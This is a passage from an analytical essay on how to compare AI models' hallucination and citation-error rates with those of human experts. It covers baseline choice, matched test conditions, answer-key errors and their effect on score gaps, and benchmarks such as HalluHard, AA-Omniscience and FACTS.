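The University of Washington (2026) announced the study's publication in *Nature* and said that OpenScholar "cited sources as accurately as human experts". In the 2024 version, that comparison comes from an automatic grader, which scored citation precision at 44.4 percent for the experts, 42.5 percent for OpenScholar with the small model and 38.0 percent for OpenScholar with GPT-4o. It is hard to believe that more than half of the experts' citations were bad. The grader checked each sentence separately, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that it could penalize a sentence if the supporting citation was in the next or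 previous one. It also marked down citations that supported a claim but weren't needed. Similar scores from a grader this strict and imperfect are weak evidence that the underlying accuracy is the same.

Both systems used models from 2024 that are now far behind the best available. Ai2 helped build OpenScholar, and its *Now in Nature* (2026) lists successors such as DR Tulu, which searches in several steps, but gives no new comparison with expert answers. FutureHouse's *Aviary* (2024) turned LitQA2 into a training environment for agents and held out 49 questions for testing.

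### Why the rates don't belong in one table

The 8 percent of medical quotations with major errors can't be compared directly with the 13.5 percent of PaperQA2's statements that were unsupported or the 24.9 percent for Wikipedia, so these figures don't show that researchers are the most reliable. The medical studies usually judged one claim at a time, while a gene statement could contain several sentences and failed if any of them did. If each sentence had an independent 8 percent chance of failing, a two-sentence statement would fail about 15 percent of the time (1 − 0.92²).

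Published papers have also been revised and usually peer reviewed, while the models' answers were first drafts. It isn't clear how much this helps researchers. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. Reviewers may be better at noticing that a paper has been misrepresented, especially one they wrote, but the 8 percent rate covers only errors they missed. A fairer comparison would use researchers' first drafts, or model answers corrected for as long as the papers were.

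The claims also differ in difficulty. Researchers choose what to cite in their own papers, and they often cite work they know well or make general statements that many papers would support. LitQA2 deliberately uses questions about details that a reader could find in only one place. A researcher who misquotes 8 percent of sources in a paper on a familiar subject could easily get a quarter of such questions wrong, as the biologists did.

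## How should a gap between experts and frontier models be read?

Even when experts and a model do the same task and the same people grade both, the gap between their scores depends on who the experts were, what conditions they worked under and how many mistakes the answer key contains. Some of the best-known hallucination benchmarks list no human score, so their results can't show whether models do better or worse than experts.

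### Who is the baseline?

A "human" score can come from average professionals, the best of several experts, or ordinary adults. Vals AI wanted its lawyers to represent average professionals. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures skill at designing machine-learning experiments rather than hallucination, set a higher bar. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience related to the eight tasks, had at least two of them attempt each task, and kept only the best attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was still 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this baseline (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

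Counting only the best human answer to each question can raise the human score substantially. If two experts each answer 70 percent of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, both are wrong on 9 percent of the questions (0.3 × 0.3), so taking the better answer to each question gives a score of 91 percent. A model that scores 80 percent would be 10 points ahead of either expert but 11 points behind that best-answer score.

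Real pairs of experts will usually fall short of 91 percent, because they tend to find the same questions hard. If a fifth of the questions are too hard for both, and each expert gets 87.5 percent of the rest right, each still scores 70 percent overall. But the better of their two answers is right only 79 percent of the time, about the same as the model.

Using the best of several attempts also requires knowing which one is best. TasteVal scores every attempt with a hidden test, but a client who gets two different answers to a legal question has no such test, and picking one at random brings the accuracy back to 70 percent. For factual questions, the best of several attempts therefore shows what experts can do, but not what a client would receive.

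Jaffe and Sherburn were also strict with the models by averaging each model's six attempts at a task but taking the best human attempt. A human attempt cost about 30 times as much on average as one by Opus 5.5. With equal budgets, the model could have made many more attempts, and its lead might well have been larger.

At the other extreme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting the percentage it outperforms. This is a sensible way to describe general ability, but it could mislead someone who wants legal advice. Because lawyers are a small share of adults, a system could outperform nearly everyone in the sample on questions about contracts and still do worse than most contract lawyers.

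The choice of human group can affect the gap more than the choice of model. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and the benchmark list published with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* includes two human scores for it. Experts with PhDs reach 65 percent, while skilled people from other fields reach 34 percent, even with web access. A model that scored 50 percent would be 15 points below the experts and 16 points above the non-experts.

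### Which conditions have to match?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out reporting rules for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Most of its rules for human baselines would also suit hallucination tests. A developer should report how many people took part, their qualifications, their scores, and the time and resources they were allowed. To earn full credit, the developer must also describe recruitment, statistical uncertainty, payment, the time people actually spent on a typical question, and any differences between the human test and the model's.

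McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation will produce an artificially low baseline. In their field, which tests models for dangerous knowledge, a low baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but in a hallucination test it makes the model look more trustworthy than it is. A company that sells the model has little incentive to look for this mistake, so readers should be more suspicious of a weak human group in a hallucination test than in a test of dangerous knowledge.

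A time limit that is generous for a model may leave a person too little time to open the sources. The lawyers in the Vals AI study averaged 23 minutes per question, while the specialists who answered OpenScholar's questions averaged 56 minutes. A score measured at one pace doesn't show how experts would perform at another. Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same limits on computing time and elapsed time, and also paid the people to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began.

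A gap between experts and models can come from their tools rather than from how carefully they work. In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues found that models with web search often couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are mainly available as PDFs. A human researcher would open the file. If people did much better on questions that rely on these papers, part of their lead would reflect access to the papers.

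Experts' pay should follow the same rule as scoring. The biologists who competed with PaperQA2, for example, had a financial reason to guess. A sample payment scheme in McCaslin and colleagues' rules, which offers $200 an hour plus bonuses for scores above 60, 70 and 80 percent, has a similar weakness. It is a good way to find out how much people know, but it would be a poor way to find out how often they make things up unless wrong answers also lowered the score.

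Experts and models also need matching instructions and response lengths. Fan and colleagues deal with length by sampling up to five claims from each response, so a model that writes 30 claims doesn't automatically look worse than one that writes six. The same method would work for human authors, although it would still reward someone who made only safe and obvious claims.

Freedom to abstain can change a score more than any of these. Suppose an expert knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess a quarter of the others correctly. If the expert has to answer everything, 70 answers are right and 30 are wrong. If the expert can decline, and does so instead of guessing, 60 are right and none are wrong. The error rate drops from 30 percent to zero with no change in the expert's knowledge.

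### What do errors in the answer key do to the gap?

Suppose that experts and a model judge whether claims are supported, and researchers compare their verdicts with an answer key in which a share *e* of the labels is wrong. A judge whose true accuracy is *a* gets a point when both the judge and the key are right. The judge also gets a point when both are wrong, because with only two possible labels, two wrong verdicts always match. If the judge's mistakes are independent of those in the key, the measured accuracy is

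*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*.

The final *e* is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, and every gap is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong (*e* = 0.1), true scores of 98 and 90 percent appear as 88.4 and 82 percent, and the 8-point gap appears as 6.4 points.

The distortion is much larger when the judges are compared by error rate. Their true error rates are 2 and 10 percent, so the better judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the other. Their measured error rates are 11.6 and 18 percent, so the better judge appears to make almost two-thirds as many.

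Solving the formula for *a* gives a correction:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

The correction works only if researchers know *e* precisely. A measured score of 88.4 percent corresponds to a true accuracy of 95.7 percent if 8 percent of the labels are wrong, 98 percent if 10 percent are, and more than 100 percent if 12 percent are. Small audits of an answer key can easily misestimate *e* by two points.

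The assumption of independent mistakes is a bigger problem, because the experts who take the test may share blind spots with those who wrote the key. *DeepFact*'s specialists, who got only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims right, would presumably have looked much better against a key written by similar specialists. Let *h* be the share of all claims on which the judge and the key are both wrong. The measured accuracy is then

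*a* − *e* + 2*h*.

Take 1,000 claims, 100 of them with a wrong label. The experts make 100 mistakes. The model makes only 20, independently of the key, so it scores 88.4 percent. The experts' score depends on how many of their mistakes match mistakes in the key:

| Experts' mistakes that match a wrong label | Experts' measured accuracy | Model's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent mistakes) | 82.0% | 88.4% |
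| 42 | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| 50 | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 88.4% |

When the experts share 50 mistakes with the answer key, they score higher than a model that makes a fifth as many errors. A narrow human lead is therefore weak evidence if similar experts wrote the key. A model's lead on such a key is more convincing, because the bias works against the model. The opposite is true when a model helped write or revise the key.

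Short-answer tests differ because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong reference answer. If a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, a respondent with true accuracy *a* scores roughly *a*(1 − *e*). An estimated 3 percent of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so even a perfect respondent would score only about 97 percent. The 95.1 percent that GPT-5's reasoning model scored with web search therefore corresponds to a true accuracy of about 98 percent.

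An expert who got every SimpleQA question right would therefore beat this model by only about two points. A model that scored 99 percent wouldn't be more accurate than that expert. It would probably have reproduced some of the wrong reference answers, perhaps by finding them on the same web pages the test writers used.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research made SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA, partly to correct wrong labels. It tests what a model knows without looking anything up. Models that can't search are much further from any ceiling than models that can. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1 percent on SimpleQA Verified.

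### What do scores mean without a human baseline?

Three widely cited benchmarks, HalluHard, AA-Omniscience and Google's FACTS, list only models in their main results. They also measure quite different things:

| Benchmark | What it counts | Best overall result |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, February 2026 | Claims with a wrong citation or one that doesn't support them; for code, responses with an invented package or function | 30.2% hallucinated (Claude Opus 4.5 with web search) |
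| AA-Omniscience v1.1, current leaderboard | Right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, without any tools | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| FACTS, December 2025 | Average accuracy on four tests of factual answers | 68.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

HalluHard's 30.2 percent hallucination rate is an average across law, research, medicine and coding. The rate is a share of claims for the first three subjects but a share of whole responses for coding, so the average isn't the chance that a given statement is false. The automatic grader also makes errors, since it disagreed with the two students about content on roughly one claim in eight. If it misjudged correct and hallucinated claims equally often, at that rate, a flawless human author would still receive a hallucination rate of about 12 percent, and Opus 4.5's measured rate of 29.6 percent on research questions would correspond to a true rate of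 about 23 percent.

AA-Omniscience has a separate figure that it calls the hallucination rate, and the name is easy to misread. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions that the model declined. Correct answers don't appear in the formula at all. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

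Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, which means that about 12 percent of its answers are wrong. The remaining 9 percent are partly correct or declined. The table compares it with an invented specialist, who answers only when sure, and an invented weak model that declines almost everything:

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | "Hallucination rate" |
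|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | about 57% |
| Invented specialist | 40 | 4 | 56 | 36 | 7% |
| Invented weak model | 5 | 8 | 87 | −3 | 8% |

The model with the highest net score has a "hallucination rate" above 50 percent, and a model that is wrong more often than right can have a rate of 8 percent. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest rates, at 4 percent, followed by the very small model LFM3-1.7B at 8 percent. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth among 36 models on net score.

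Jackson and colleagues designed the questions so that only an expert in the field would know the answers, but that is a design goal, not a measured human score. A fair baseline would need specialists in each of the 42 topics to answer from memory, knowing that declining was better than guessing. The leaderboard doesn't show whether these specialists would get more or fewer than 12 in 100 wrong.

The four parts of FACTS also treat errors differently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of answers from memory, answers found with a search tool, answers about images, and long answers based on a supplied document. An answer about an image fails if it leaves out an essential fact, even if everything in it is true. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 46.9 percent of the image tests, but 58.8 percent of its answers contained no contradiction.

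On the search questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8 percent correctly and Claude Opus 4.1 answered 65 percent. But Claude declined 26.9 percent of the questions and Gemini only 4.4 percent, so Claude gave about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions and Gemini about 12. A reader who wants the fewest wrong answers would therefore rank Claude above Gemini, the reverse of the benchmark's order.

The part of FACTS that measures grounding relies on automatic judges that make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 responses that had known labels and chose among them by a score that takes both kinds of error into account. The two highest-scoring combinations used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The published percentages imply these results:

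| Judge | Passed grounded responses | Passed ungrounded responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 35 of 68 (51%) | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 22 of 68 (32%) | 71.6% |

A judge's errors shrink the measured gap between experts and a model. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the judge passes grounded and ungrounded responses. That difference is 0.32 when Gemini 2.5 Flash is the judge and 0.40 when GPT-5 is. If people produced grounded responses 10 percentage points more often than a model did, the measured gap would be only 3 to 4 points.

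An author whose responses were all grounded would get an average of about 78 percent from these two judges. The best model on this part, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2 percent. This doesn't show that Gemini is nearly perfect, because the judges' error rates probably don't carry over exactly to the leaderboard. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 percent, although the same judges would pass about 42 percent of responses even if none were grounded. A separate rule that fails responses that don't properly address the request may explain part of that difference. Still, a score of 74 percent doesn't show that 26 percent of the responses contain hallucinations.

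If researchers added people to these benchmarks, the way the questions were chosen would favor the people. Cheng and colleagues kept only memory questions that five openly available models had all answered incorrectly, and dropped search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Jackson and colleagues also used models to check that their questions were hard enough. In an extreme case, a model and an expert might each answer 90 percent of questions correctly, but if researchers kept only the questions the model missed, the model would score zero and the expert might still score close to 90 percent. Testing different models from the ones used for selection weakens this effect but may not eliminate it, because models often share gaps in their knowledge.

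McCaslin and colleagues accept that a human baseline is sometimes infeasible or uninformative, but they want developers to explain why it is missing and to offer another reference point. The easiest option is to compare a model with earlier models, though they warn that this can hide the absolute level of performance. On AA-Omniscience, for example, the best net score was 4.8 in November 2025 and is now 67, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Models have clearly improved a great deal, but these scores don't show whether they have overtaken specialists.

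### Do models now make fewer mistakes than people?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he suspected that models probably hallucinate less than people do, but in more surprising ways. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, goes further and says that language models no longer hallucinate.

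HalluHard is good evidence against Huang's claim, and so are the roughly 12 wrong answers in 100 from the current leader on AA-Omniscience. Neither result counts against Amodei's claim, because a model can make many mistakes and still make fewer than people. Only author baselines can test his claim, and their results vary by task. The lawyers in the Vals AI study scored below the AI products, while clinicians writing from recordings included fewer invented details than AI scribes. A claim of "less than humans" must also specify which humans, for the same reasons as any other baseline.

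The second half of Amodei's remark may matter more in practice. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to guess about the real ones, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, they had seen just enough about the real items to attempt an answer. In longer conversations, models also built on their own mistakes, and 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later.

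An average error rate hides how easily a reader could catch the errors. HalluHard has unusually good data on this, because it records reference errors and content errors separately. Subtracting the claims with a wrong reference from all the hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source for something it doesn't support. These are the results for research questions:

| Model | All hallucinated claims | Wrong or invented reference | Real reference that doesn't support the claim |
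|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| The same, with web search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| The same, with web search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Web search lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate by almost 23 points, but nearly all of the improvement came from fewer fabricated references, which a reader could have caught by looking up the title. The share of claims citing real sources that didn't support them hardly changed. Checking that each source exists would have caught 37 percent of the model's hallucinated claims without search, but only 12 percent with it. Search reduced both kinds of error for Opus 4.5, so the pattern seen in GPT-5.2 isn't inevitable.

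A model with a lower error rate than an expert can still leave more errors in the finished text if editors catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose that an expert makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 claims and an editor catches 80 percent of them, while a model makes 10 and the editor catches 40 percent. Four of the expert's mistakes and six of the model's would remain. Comparing only the error rates before editing would miss this. These figures are invented, and an editor who knew what to look for could reverse the result.

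Averages also hide how serious errors are, because most of the studies so far count a wrong page number and a wrong drug dose as one error each. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting a model's maximum score as well as its average, because one dangerous answer can matter more than typical performance. Hallucination studies could similarly report the most serious error in each document. Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is stricter and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

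Fabrication is sometimes no worse than an ordinary mistake. If a doctor misremembers a dose and a model invents the same dose, the patient faces the same risk. The origin of an error matters mainly when it affects how often the error happens, how serious it is or whether someone will notice it.

### Should the comparison be with people who use AI?

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure how much more people can achieve with an AI system than without it, rather than set people against models. Their main reason is social. They think that benchmarks steer development, and that testing whether a model can beat a person encourages companies to build replacements for workers. This argument has no direct bearing on whether people or models hallucinate less.

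Another of their arguments does. They cite research by Bansal and others which found that making a model more accurate by itself can make the team of person and model less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the model will be wrong. A simple formula shows how this could happen. If a model is wrong on a share *p* of claims, and a reviewer corrects a share *d* of those but spoils a share *w* of the correct ones, the final error rate is

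*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*w*.

A model that is less accurate on its own can still produce a more accurate document after review. For example, suppose reviewers never introduce an error into a correct claim. One model is wrong on 5 percent of claims, but it writes so confidently that reviewers correct only a fifth of its errors, leaving 4 percent of claims wrong. Another is wrong on 8 percent but marks the claims it is unsure of, so reviewers correct three-fifths of its errors, leaving 3.2 percent wrong.

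The evidence that Kulveit and colleagues cite is mixed on whether people do better when they work with AI. In a 2024 study, people working with AI assessed systematic reviews correctly 89 to 96 percent of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. In another study, experts did worse creative work when a model wrote the draft, because they stayed too close to it. In a third, adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination and trust. The finding about drafts is a particular concern for hallucination because many AI products, including medical scribes, write a draft for an expert to correct.

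Tests with real reviewers are slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI models that imitate people for early tests, and real participants for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show too little fatigue and bias. This limitation seems serious here, because tired or overly trusting reviewers are the ones who would let a hallucination through.

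The team comparison is most useful when a professional will check the model's work and take responsibility for it. It is much less useful for a chatbot that gives medical information directly to patients, because nobody checks for errors before the patients act on it. Kulveit and colleagues still see a use for standalone tests and give self-driving cars as an example of a system that needs them.

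A study of experts working with AI still needs a baseline of experts working alone. If experts with AI make errors in 3 percent of their claims, that is better than an error rate of 6 percent without it but worse than one of 2 percent. A good study would therefore test experts alone, the model alone and experts with the model, and check all the results in the same way. If the model alone did best, the experts' corrections would be making its work worse, and a study that only compared experts with and without AI could not detect this.
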